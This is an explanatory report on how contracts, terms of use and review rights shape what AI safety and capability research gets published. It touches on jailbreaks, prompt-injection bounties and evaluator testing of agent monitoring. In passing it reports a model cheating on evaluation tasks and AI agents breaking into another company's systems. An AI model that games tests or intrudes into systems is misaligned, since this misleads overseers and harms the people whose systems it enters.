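# Publication restrictions in AI research: how they arise and how they are tracked

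## What a publication restriction is

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR did the work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the write-up before METR could post it. METR says the review changed no conclusions, though OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

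A publication restriction is any term, rule or threat that lets someone other than the author delay, change or prevent the publication of research. Companies that pay for university research, drug makers that sponsor clinical trials and government agencies that fund sensitive work all write such terms into their contracts. AI research is particularly exposed to these restrictions because much of it studies systems that a few companies own, and an outsider who wants to examine an unreleased model has to accept the owner's conditions first. This applies both to safety research, meant mainly to find or reduce the risks of AI systems, and to capability research, meant mainly to make AI systems able to do more.

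American universities often use the phrase more narrowly. Iowa State University's *How to Identify Publication Restrictions* (2024) counts a clause as a restriction only if it requires someone's approval to publish, delays publication by more than 120 days or forbids it. A shorter check for confidential material is a "publication review". The distinction comes from export-control law, which forbids sharing certain technology with foreign nationals but exempts fundamental research that researchers are free to publish. One badly worded clause can therefore make it hard for foreign students to work on a project.

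The federal rule, *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, comes from BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, and does not specify a number of days for review. For privately sponsored work, it allows a check that publication would not compromise patent rights, provided any delay is temporary, and a check that the sponsor's proprietary information has not been included by mistake. The Ohio Attorney General points out in *Publication Rights* that the separate rules for arms exports do not explicitly allow either check. A survey that uses the export-control definition will therefore find fewer restrictions than one that counts every review period.

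### From notice to ban

| Form | What the other party may do | What the author can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Learn that a publication is coming | Publish as planned |
| Review period | Read the manuscript for a fixed time and comment | Disregard the comments and publish when the time is up |
| Delay | Hold the manuscript back beyond the review, often for a patent filing | Publish everything, later |
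| Redaction | Remove specified information | Publish the rest |
| Approval right, or veto | Refuse publication, or attach conditions to it | Publish only with consent |
| Ban | Enforce a standing prohibition | Nothing, until someone lifts it |

A review period and an approval right differ in what happens if the sponsor never answers. The author can publish once a review period ends, but under an approval right the author cannot publish without an answer. Two of the sample clauses on which Iowa State University tests its readers give a government agency thirty days to comment. One of them also bars the contractor from publishing without the agency's written consent, which makes it a restriction rather than a review. A review can also become a restriction if it lasts too long. A thirty-day review that can be extended by ninety days narrowly passes the university's test, but a possible delay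 of 180 days fails it.

Redaction is the hardest form to place on the scale, because its strength depends on how the contract defines confidential information and on whether the author may tell readers that something is missing. In a mild case described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can require narrowly defined cuts to METR's reports but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a cut without revealing what it hid. An author can also publish a redaction statement, which says whether anyone removed information and whether it mattered to the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where the report says otherwise, no further redacted information was important to METR's conclusions.

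The strictest definitions of "confidential" cover the study's own findings. In the contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the term includes anything an evaluator produces by using an unreleased model. A right to redact confidential information under that definition could be used to remove everything in a report, which would make it hard to distinguish from a veto.

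Bans mostly come from governments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives two American examples. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons design is classified by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government prohibit publication of patent applications that bear on national security.

### Confidentiality and non-disparagement

A confidentiality agreement forbids disclosing specified information, whether flattering or damaging. It usually stops applying to a fact that becomes public through no fault of the person who signed. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticizing a company, even if the criticism reveals nothing secret.

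A confidentiality agreement keeps evidence out of published research, while a non-disparagement clause keeps out an author's criticism, even when it is based on public evidence. For example, if a former employee wants to write that a company's published safety policy is weak, and cites only the policy, a non-disparagement clause can forbid the essay but a confidentiality agreement does not. If the essay instead praised the company but revealed an unreleased model's design, the confidentiality agreement could forbid it and the non-disparagement clause would not.

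OpenAI had terms of this second kind for its staff. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed in 2024 that the company was dropping an indefinite non-disparagement clause, as The Hindu reported in *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI partners with AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI also gave up a power to revoke stock options it had already granted, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. The risk of losing stock options can keep people from criticizing a company even if it never sues them.

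### Five positions and what binds each

An employee signs an employment contract, which usually includes or comes with a confidentiality agreement, and must follow the company's internal rules on publishing. Outsiders tend to take this control for granted. For example, the US register of clinical trials collects descriptions of agreements that stop investigators from discussing or publishing results, but it excludes agreements with investigators the sponsor employs, according to the definition in the Lupus Research Alliance's *Glossary*.

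For an academic with a sponsor, publication restrictions are set out in a sponsored research agreement, a contract under which a company or agency pays a university or institute for a research project. They can also appear in a side agreement. Iowa State University warns its staff that a side agreement giving the sponsor the right to approve publications in advance removes the export-control exemption, just as a clause in the contract would.

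A grantee receives money towards a project and accepts the conditions of the award, which can be light or very heavy. The national-security controls that BIS lists for research with US government funding include prepublication review with a right to withhold permission to publish.

External evaluators, organisations outside an AI company that test its models or review its safety claims, sign an evaluation contract and a confidentiality agreement. At Anthropic, the publication terms currently loosen as evaluators get more access, which trust seems to explain better than secrecy does. Reuters describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier have narrow access and need approval to publish. Embedded evaluators, in the highest tier, have staff who work inside the company with access close to an employee's, and can publish subject to redactions.

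Ordinary users of a model agree to terms of use. The company doesn't review their manuscripts, but its terms can restrict the research earlier by forbidding the sort of probing that would expose a flaw. A user who probes anyway risks a closed account or a legal threat. For this reason, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) treats a legal safe harbour, in which evaluators can break the usual terms without fear of reprimand, as part of external testing.

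One organisation can be in two of these positions at once. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish anything based on private information about GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could freely publish the parts of its evaluation that depended only on information that had since become public.

### The reasons, and which of them an outsider can check

OpenAI gives two reasons for approving what evaluators publish: confidentiality and factual accuracy. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that deeper access can leak intellectual property, give adversaries ways around a model's safeguards, and damage a company's reputation if worrying behaviour becomes public. The other usual reasons for restricting publication are patents, privacy and national security.

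Patent protection is the easiest reason for a restriction to check. Patent applications normally become public in time, so an outsider can see whether a sponsor that asked for a ninety-day delay ever filed one. Once the sponsor has filed, the reason no longer applies. Claims of inaccuracy can also be checked, provided the disputed passage appears somewhere. Accuracy is a good reason to let a company read a draft but a poor reason to let it refuse publication, since a company that thinks a figure is wrong can say so in public and let readers compare.

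An outsider can only partly check a claim that a restriction protects privacy. Anyone can see that a study used customer conversations and that these deserve protection, but an outsider can't tell whether a particular deleted paragraph would have exposed a customer.

Restrictions based on trade secrets, information hazards (true information whose spread could help someone cause harm) or national security are hard for outsiders to check, because checking would require the withheld material. This is hardest when the secret is itself the finding. A person with knowledge of past dealings between AI companies and evaluators told Reuters that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what one needs to know to judge a model's risk. For information hazards, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a committee with named members,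 including someone unaffiliated with the study, sign a public record of each decision to withhold. It argues that without such a procedure, the exception for information hazards risks becoming "a cover for selective opacity". Readers could use the record to check who made the decision and how, but they still couldn't see the material the committee reviewed.

A company has little to gain by giving reputation as its reason for a cut, so an outsider can only infer it, for example from drafts in which the deleted passages are consistently the unflattering ones. Some agreements now explicitly rule out reputation as a reason. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms that Apollo Research, another evaluator, published for its work inside OpenAI. Under those terms, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable".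 This clause is useful, but Apollo and OpenAI would still have to argue in private over the real reason for a redaction.

### Three quantities

Claims about how common restrictions are can refer to how many agreements contain one, how often the other party invokes it, or how often it changes what the public learns, and these numbers can be very different.

In a hypothetical set of 100 agreements between AI companies and outside researchers, each covering one study, 20 contain no restriction, 45 give the company a thirty-day review period, and 35 give it the right to approve publication. The companies ask for a cut or a delay in 20 of the studies. In 4 of those 20, the published version gives readers a different view of the model than the draft would have.

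Of the 100 agreements, 80 contain a restriction, or 35 in the narrower university sense. Companies invoked a restriction in 20 studies, a quarter of those where they could. In four of those 20, the public learned something different from what the draft would have told them. A critic could therefore cite the 80 restrictive agreements, and a company the 96 reports that gave readers the same view of the model as the drafts would have, and both would be accurate.

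The three quantities also require different evidence: contract texts for the first, correspondence between the parties for the second, and both the draft and the published version for the third, plus someone's judgement about which differences matter. A simple count also gives a trivial change the same weight as the removal of a warning about a dangerous model.

A publication restriction can reduce what the public learns even when it leaves a report's conclusions unchanged. When METR reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI had a right of review and used it. METR (2025) reports that it made one material edit, deleting a comparison between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft because OpenAI regards such drafts as confidential. METR's conclusions stayed the same, but readers lost a comparison that had helped to show how OpenAI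 followed up a recommendation to state its risk thresholds clearly.

The redactions in METR's report on GPT-5 were comparable. In a forum comment, Lucas Sato of METR listed them as details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He wrote that none affected the conclusions or the tone. He is probably right, but readers have to trust METR on this, and METR depends on OpenAI for access to the next model.

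### Self-censorship

That dependence can shape a report before any company sees it. Self-censorship happens when authors leave out or soften a finding because they expect trouble, such as a fight over the draft, the loss of a contract or a legal threat. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that evaluators who rely on a developer for future work, or who grow close to its staff, have reason to soften what they find. This can happen without a clause restricting publication, though such a clause makes it more likely.

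When authors drop a finding because they expect the company to object, there is no request, no redaction and usually no earlier draft to show it. If this happened in 6 of the 60 restricted studies in the invented agreements where the company never stepped in, the restrictions changed what the public learned in 10 studies, but the record shows only 4. A low rate of intervention can therefore mean either that companies are tolerant or that authors have learned what to leave out.

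Authors seldom admit to self-censorship, and even they can find it hard to distinguish from ordinary editorial judgement. The AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research made a partial admission about their report on an investigation they carried out after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Reuters, they stood by their findings but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

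Institutions can also withhold research. In October 2024, about 40 researchers at an exercise run by the US standards agency NIST found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems, but NIST never published the report. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that NIST withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's article *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. NIST declined to comment. The public knows about the study only because some of the people involved talked to a reporter.

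## What contracts, grants and terms of use say

Much of the text that governs AI research is public. Universities post the publication clauses they will sign, and AI companies post their terms of use. A reader can work out from either who may delay a paper and on what grounds.

### A publication clause, step by step

Most publication clauses in sponsored research agreements follow the same steps. The researchers send the sponsor a manuscript, and the sponsor has a fixed number of days to look for its own confidential information and for inventions worth patenting. The university removes the confidential information and, if the sponsor wants a patent, delays the paper long enough for someone to file the application. The researchers can then publish, even if the sponsor dislikes the results.

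NCURA's *Patent Clauses in Industrial Research Agreements*, from the American association of university research administrators, includes a model clause that lets a sponsor delay publication. The university may publish if it gives the sponsor a copy at least 30 days ahead. If the sponsor asks within those 30 days for time to file a patent application, the university agrees to wait another 60. The extension exists because in much of the world an inventor who publishes before filing loses the right to a patent.

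The first window is 45 days in a contracting guide from the National Academies Press and 60 days in three Auburn University contracts. It is also 60 days in the contract in Law Insider's *Publication and Academic Rights*. Under that contract, the sponsor has 30 of those days to request a patent application, and the university has up to 60 days from the request to file it.

Auburn's terms are mild in other ways. The sponsor gets a copy only if it asks for one and must raise any objection within the window, and Auburn promises only "fair consideration" of its comments. But the contracts keep the sponsor anonymous in publications unless it chooses otherwise, so readers may never learn that a company reviewed the paper.

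A review can become a stronger restriction when it requires removing confidential information. Under the contract in Law Insider's *Publication and Copyrights*, the university must remove any trade secret or confidential information before it submits the paper. The contract limits a patent delay to at most 60 extra days, but it sets no date for restoring deleted passages.

A lot therefore depends on what counts as confidential. According to UIDP, a group of universities and companies that publishes guidance on research contracts, industry's position is that results may depend on or derive from information a company supplied in confidence, and that the company keeps the right to control disclosure of that information. This creates a difficulty in machine learning. If a lab trains a model on private customer records lent by a sponsor, the records are clearly confidential. Whether the model's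 error rate or the fact that it works worse for some customers than for others is also confidential depends on the contract's wording.

University of Texas guidance tells contract staff what to do with a sentence that makes the results themselves confidential. Their first choice should be to delete it, and their second to add a cross-reference to the university's right to publish. In the same guidance, Ramsey, in *Publication*, lists the terms to look out for:

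- a right for the sponsor to approve publications
- an unreasonably long review
- a further delay to protect intellectual property, with no time limit
- a right for the sponsor to put out a joint publication before the university may publish
- ownership by the sponsor of the study's data or results, anywhere in the agreement

The ownership term is the easiest to miss because it doesn't look like a publication term and may be many pages from the publication clause. UIDP notes that universities often let faculty keep the copyright in their papers. Keeping the copyright doesn't help an author much if the sponsor owns the data behind the paper.

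UIDP also points out that results are generally published after the agreement has ended. The parties therefore have to specify whether the sponsor's review rights continue after the agreement ends, or they will argue about it later.

### A dated example

Suppose a university group has written a machine-learning paper with company funding under NCURA's clause. In this invented example, the group is aiming for a conference with a submission deadline of 28 January 2027, and the deadline for the next suitable one is 13 May.

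| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14 December 2026 | The authors send the sponsor the manuscript, which starts the 30-day review |
| 13 January 2027 | The review ends, and on this last day the sponsor asks for time to file a patent |
| 28 January | The conference deadline passes |
| 14 March | The 60-day extension ends, and the authors may publish |
| 13 May | The authors submit to the next conference |

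If the sponsor had asked for nothing, the authors could have submitted on 13 January, 15 days before the deadline. The patent request makes them miss it by 45 days. Because conferences take papers only on fixed dates, the 60-day extension delays submission by 105 days. The authors can still post the paper online from 14 March.

To be sure of making the January deadline, the group would have had to send the manuscript to the sponsor by 30 October 2026, 90 days ahead. Few machine-learning papers are finished that early, because groups tend to run experiments until the last week. If the group adds new results in December, it is safer to send the sponsor the new version too, but the sponsor can then argue that the 30 days start again.

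The length of the review and the event it is counted back from both matter. A 45-day review would have ended on the day of the deadline. Under a 60-day review like Auburn's, the authors would have had to wait until 12 February and would have missed the conference, even if nobody had raised a patent concern. Auburn and the National Academies Press count back from submission, while NCURA counts back from "the intended publication". Under NCURA's wording, authors could argue that sending a paper to a conference that keeps submissions confidential is not publishing it, so they may submit in January as long as nothing appears before 14 March. They would be wise to get the sponsor's agreement in writing, since the conference's reviewers will see anything in the paper that the sponsor thinks is patentable.

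The sponsor in this example asked for what the clause allows, and the total of 90 days is within Iowa State University's 120-day limit.

### The fundamental-research rule

American universities have a strong reason to refuse approval rights, based more on national security policy than on academic principle. In 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189, which is still the basis of US policy on open research. It covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, but not proprietary research or product development. Under the directive, federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If the government needs to keep such work secret, it should classify it, and agencies should not restrict unclassified work unless a statute provides for it.

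The directive binds federal agencies, so a company can still write a veto over publication into a contract with a university. Universities have reason to refuse such a clause because they lose the export-control exemption for fundamental research if their researchers accept proprietary or national-security restrictions on publishing.

If a chip maker pays a university lab to work on hardware for training AI models, and the lab agrees to publish only with the company's consent, the work no longer counts as fundamental research and the unpublished technology comes under the export rules. Those rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even when it happens inside the United States. Before a foreign doctoral student joins the project, the university has to work out which technology is involved and whether sharing it with someone of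 that nationality needs a licence.

Often no export licence is needed, because much technology can go to most countries without one and anything the lab has already published falls outside the rules. The university still has to check, and keep checking as the project and its staff change. That work is reason enough for a contracts office to strike out the clause.

The exemption depends on whether the researchers accepted a restriction, so a university can lose it by agreeing to a sponsor's veto, even if the sponsor never uses it. University lawyers therefore have an incentive to insist on a review period instead of an approval right, though a sponsor that is paying for next year's project may get its way under either.

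### Grants and free credits

Publication terms for government funding vary widely by programme. The National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic research outside medicine, expects grantees to publish significant findings promptly. Awards with national-security controls can give the government a veto over publication. Philanthropic funders' terms are harder to determine because their grant agreements are ordinarily private.

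AI companies also support outside research, often with free use of their models instead of money. Through its *Researcher Access Program*, OpenAI gives researchers credits that last 12 months, and it asks applicants to read its *Sharing & publication policy* before they apply. In that policy, OpenAI accepts that outsiders should be able to evaluate its products and find their weaknesses, and it sets no review period. For papers on security or misuse, however, OpenAI "may want to take appropriate actions to protect our users".

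OpenAI does not say what those actions are. They could be harmless, such as fixing the flaw, or could include closing the author's account. The vagueness has some legal significance because OpenAI's *Business Terms* make the publication policy and the usage policies part of the contract with every customer who accepts those terms. An older copy of the publication policy, held by the terms-tracking project ToS;DR, also invited researchers to give OpenAI advance notice of a publication and added "though not required". The current text omits this invitation. The omission created no duty to give notice, but it removed the only phrase that ruled out such a duty.

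The more important limit is on the experiments. OpenAI tells applicants to its credit programme that safety researchers are "still bound to our Usage Policies", and it has guidance for those who have received a warning or lost access while doing safety work. So OpenAI knows that its enforcement affects some of the researchers it subsidises.

OpenAI sets tighter conditions for models it has not yet released. Its *Early Access Terms* (2024) let safety researchers try models such as o3-mini before launch, but only for safety research. The company could read their prompts and the models' answers to enforce the terms, and could stop their access.

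Anthropic's programmes are similar. The company offers free credits for work on safety and alignment topics "that we consider high priority", according to its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026). Under the rules of a separate programme, for scientists who use Claude in their own fields, researchers take part in surveys and interviews, and Anthropic may publish anonymised findings from them.

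A company that gives researchers credits has little need for a publication clause, because it chooses the topics at the start and can end access if it dislikes the direction of the work. But a researcher who has finished the experiments can publish the results without showing anyone a draft, which is more freedom than NCURA's clause gives a sponsored academic.

### Seven companies' terms in 2024

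Researchers who use a model without a special arrangement depend on its terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest review of these terms from a safety researcher's point of view. (Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws.) It records whether OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere had policies that gave researchers access, protected them legally, explained how the company enforced its rules, and let users appeal suspensions.

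The terms of use for popular systems prohibited much of what safety researchers do. They banned jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to produce what its safeguards should block, as well as other ways around those safeguards and methods of getting forbidden pictures out of image generators. A company suing in the United States might rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, or on the part of copyright law that forbids breaking technical locks.

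Several companies already had safe harbours for good-faith testing, but these mostly covered conventional security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account. They did not cover ways to make a model write hate speech. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which weakens the protection for anyone whose findings might embarrass them. Cohere had no formal safe harbour but was more permissive in one respect, because it allowed adversarial attacks on its model if the tester reported the harmful outputs at once and used them only to document the attack responsibly.

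A researcher who lost an account often had no way to appeal. Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process at only three of the companies they reviewed, OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when enforcing a rule.

The study also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended people doing research in the public interest. The evidence for this is thinner than for the policies. Longpre and colleagues withhold most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. They do describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist who showed that Midjourney reproduced copyrighted images and whose account the company repeatedly suspended. Southen is a co-author of the study, so this account, though not necessarily wrong, comes from a party to the dispute.

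Longpre and colleagues base their account of the effect on publication on informal talks among themselves and with their colleagues. Some researchers did not know whether they were allowed to publish an exploit, so they shared it only with close contacts. Others chose to study milder problems, such as attacks that produce text instead of offensive images. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is skewed because it leaves out people who never started such research because of the legal risk. That probably makes the problem look smaller than it is. On the other hand, researchers who have had trouble with a company are the most likely to write a paper about it, which could bias the account in the other direction.

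Under the proposed legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under the technical safe harbour, it would promise not to close their accounts, and an independent appeals process would back that promise. The proposal allows some delay to publication, since researchers would keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period after reporting it, usually 90 days.

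One objection is that anyone caught misusing a model will claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection would depend on what the person did, judged afterwards, and that researchers could register their plans in advance through a university or other trusted body. A company could then suspend any suspicious account that had no matching registration. This seems a good answer for academics backed by an institution, but it is less helpful for someone like Southen, who worked alone. Longpre and colleagues also acknowledge that they need to address counterarguments to their proposals more fully.

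### What the companies have changed

OpenAI was the first company to act. In January 2024, after reading a draft of the study, it extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and to academic research on model safety. In a 2024 copy of its page on Bugcrowd, a platform where companies pay outsiders who report flaws, OpenAI promises safe harbour for "model issues research" that follows its policy. Longpre and colleagues thought OpenAI's safe harbour came closer to full legal protection than any other company's, though they could not tell exactly which activities it covered. They had also emailed OpenAI to ask how its usage policy applied to research, but got no reply.

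Progress after that was slow. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Stanford HAI, February 2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, although more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter asking for it. The brief shares authors with the 2024 study and relies on the same review of seven companies, so the two are not independent counts.

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) has a safe harbour for people who find security holes in the company's websites and applications. The safe harbour excludes red teaming and adversarial testing of its models, and Anthropic has sole discretion over who counts as acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues had criticised both features a year earlier. Anthropic invites people to report jailbreaks by email but does not extend the safe harbour to them.

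Under the same policy, a researcher who wants to be presumed to be acting in good faith must not disclose a vulnerability to anyone until Anthropic has given written notice. The company's policy on HackerOne, another bounty platform, has the same condition. Anthropic says it supports the right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing, but it sets no deadline for giving notice. If Anthropic never gives notice, the researcher has to keep quiet or give up the presumption of good faith, so the condition works more like an approval right than a review period.

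Both companies now pay outsiders for some kinds of safety finding, but on quite different terms. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, which here means one that works across a wide range of dangerous questions about biological threats. Participants have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's consent to publish any jailbreak they find, "even resolved ones", or to disclose details of the safeguards they tested. Anthropic may publish whatever they submit.

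Keeping a working jailbreak for biological weapons out of print is reasonable, but the same rule is harder to justify for one that Anthropic has already fixed. A jailbreak that no longer works on Anthropic's models might still work on another company's, or help someone devise a new attack. Those risks would justify some delay, or leaving out the prompts, but they don't explain why the ban has no end date.

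OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety flaws in March. It covers, among other things, attacks in which hidden text takes over a user's AI agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's data, provided the attack works at least half the time. The programme excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns for them on subjects such as biological risk. Researchers can now earn money for reporting many AI-specific flaws, but the work most clearly against the rules in 2024 remains outside both companies' public programmes.

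In January 2026 HackerOne, which doesn't build AI models, published the most direct follow-up to the 2024 proposal, a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* exempts good-faith research from conflicting terms of service on a limited basis, promises not to take legal action, and agrees to make it known that the research was in good faith if someone else sues the researcher. This is close to the legal half of what Longpre and colleagues asked for, but the statement doesn't include an appeals process for closed accounts or specify when a researcher may publish.

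Adoption of HackerOne's framework is voluntary. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes both Anthropic and OpenAI as generally keeping tighter control over outside security research. Neither company answered CyberScoop's request for comment. A private promise matters because the US Department of Justice's 2022 policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research may not cover all AI research, as HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop.

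### Terms that catch other kinds of research

Terms of use also affect research other than safety testing. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in force in November 2025. It sorts the prohibitions into fifteen categories, only four of which all five companies covered. One of the four was platform abuse, which often includes breaching a model's guardrails, so red teaming could still violate these terms.

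The other examples come mainly from social science. OpenAI barred users from inferring people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety reasons, and from classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits. Anthropic barred systems that infer a person's emotions, with similar exceptions. A psychologist who uses a model to rate how lonely the writers of a set of posts sound could breach either company's terms, depending on how one reads them. Several companies also forbid passing a chatbot off as a human, though psychologists routinely deceive their subjects with an ethics board's approval.

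OpenAI also forbade use for national security or intelligence purposes "without our review and approval". A researcher studying online signs of violent extremism, perhaps with money from a defence ministry, would need that approval, but Davidson and colleagues found no link or procedure for requesting the review.

These are the authors' readings of the terms. They interviewed no affected researchers and don't report any company enforcing these clauses against an academic study. Companies presumably wrote the rules with employers and police forces in mind, and might well not object to a sentiment analysis. But a university lawyer who is asked whether a study complies will go by the text, which has no exception for research. Davidson and colleagues suggest adding a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight.

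### Older software licences

Restrictions on publishing test results are much older than language models. In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, helped publish speed tests of several database programs, and Oracle's did badly. Oracle later added a licence term forbidding customers to disclose benchmark results without its consent. Other database companies copied it, and programmers still call such a term a DeWitt clause.

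At least one American court has ruled against a ban on publishing reviews and test results. Network Associates, which sold McAfee antivirus software, forbade customers to publish reviews or benchmark results without its permission. After it invoked the rule against a magazine that had reviewed its firewall, New York's attorney general sued, and in 2003 a state court barred the company from using the language. The court found the wording deceptive because it suggested that the ban had a basis in law beyond the company's own wishes. The court did not decide whether a plainly worded ban would be allowed.

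A DeWitt clause lets customers run any test they like but forbids them to publish the results. AI companies' terms usually forbid some tests instead, and researchers routinely publish ordinary benchmark results for commercial models. This may be worse for safety, because a customer bound by a DeWitt clause could still run a test and report the result to a regulator or a court, while a ban on the test itself prevents anyone from getting a result to report.

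### Anthropic's usage-data pilot

Some of the most useful evidence about AI is in companies' records of how people use their models. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside teams study some of this evidence: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes the terms. The company's right of review covered four subjects: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. Outside these, the teams could publish their findings, "even if they are inconvenient for Anthropic".

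The list is short and includes no general right of approval, which makes the agreement better for the researchers than many that safety research depends on. Anthropic still has a good deal of control, most of it before anyone writes a paper. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) sets out the stages.

No outside researcher saw a conversation. Each team wrote a list of questions, such as what task the user was working on, and Anthropic's staff helped put them into a form the system could handle. The teams tried the questions out on a public set of chat records, and Anthropic's lawyers and privacy staff approved the final version. Claude then answered the questions for about 250,000 conversations, software grouped similar answers into clusters, and Claude described each cluster. Anthropic's staff read every cluster and decided which ones to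 pass on. The teams had about 60 days to analyse the material and send in a first write-up. Anthropic checked the write-ups for accuracy and asked for some corrections to how they described its method.

Anthropic published figures for what it cut, which is rare:

| Team | Share of reviewed clusters altered or removed | Share of conversations in them |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
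| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figure leaves out one entire question, which Anthropic removed because it suspected that bad wording had produced misleading clusters. Anthropic may well have been right, since the system gives an answer for every conversation, even when the conversation doesn't support one. But the company made this judgement about research quality before the researchers had the data.

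Anthropic says that it cut clusters on misuse only where they showed *how* users got around its safeguards, and shared those that showed what people were trying to do. It gave the teams a reason for each cut. The distinction is sensible, but it means that the few percent it cut would have told an outsider the most about whether the safeguards work. The loss hardly matters for a study of loneliness or office work, but it could cover most of the subject for a study of jailbreaks.

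Anthropic has released the exact outputs that the teams received, so other researchers can check the analysis but not the cuts. The company also chose teams it already knew and trusted, and paid for the runs. When it announced the results in August 2026, only Stanford's full write-up was public. Oxford and METR were still working on theirs, so it is early to judge how well the promise about inconvenient findings holds up. Stanford's main results are not obviously damaging. One is that people bring Claude more high-stakes work than earlier research had suggested.

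One company's terms can vary widely with the subject of the research. The pilot lets academics who study how people use Claude publish almost anything, while bug bounty participants who break Claude's safeguards need consent to publish anything about it, even after the flaw is fixed. The danger of the information explains some of this difference. The stricter terms also cover the findings that would reflect worst on the product.

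### What the documents leave out

Public contracts are an unrepresentative sample. Law Insider takes many of its contracts from listed companies' filings with the US securities regulator, so it over-represents deals that mattered to investors. Model clauses and university checklists show what a university asks for at the start of a negotiation, but the signed agreement may be less favourable to the university, particularly if the sponsor is large and the laboratory needs the money.

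Even a complete publication clause can omit important restrictions that are set out in other documents. The contract in Law Insider's *Publication and Copyrights* obliges the university to remove confidential information, but a separate confidentiality agreement, attached as an exhibit, defines that information. OpenAI's business terms incorporate several other policies and any further guidelines that the company provides in writing. Iowa State University warns its staff about side agreements that professors sign directly with sponsors. Such an agreement may not be in the university's own files, let alone available to the public.

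A company's terms of use don't show how strictly it enforces them. In 2024, OpenAI and Midjourney both had terms that prohibited much of the research Longpre and colleagues wanted to protect. In their experience, OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, and its models were among the most studied in the field. Midjourney closed more researchers' accounts than any other company that they knew of.

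## What outside evaluators report about company control of their findings

Evaluation contracts are rarely public, but some evaluators now disclose the terms they worked under and what the company changed. METR has published the longest series of such statements. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access to their models.

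The series in the table starts with METR's report on GPT-5 in August 2025. It includes METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, both about Anthropic's assessments of its own models. METR worked with Redwood Research on the last two projects in the table. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026) gives the terms for the October project, a test of how OpenAI monitors its agents.

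| Date and subject | Access | Who could approve or redact | What readers did not get | What the evaluator said of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, GPT-5 | The model's reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a checklist | OpenAI reviewed the report | Checklist details, longer extracts of reasoning, context on an interim report | No effect on conclusions or tone, according to Sato |
| October 2025, gpt-oss | OpenAI's testing methods | OpenAI had a right of review | A comparison of OpenAI's paper with an earlier draft | Conclusions unchanged |
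| October 2025, Anthropic's pilot sabotage report | The unredacted report, internal evidence, one employee interview | Anthropic reviewed METR's text under a mutual confidentiality agreement | Anthropic's answers to a checklist | No change to conclusions or tone |
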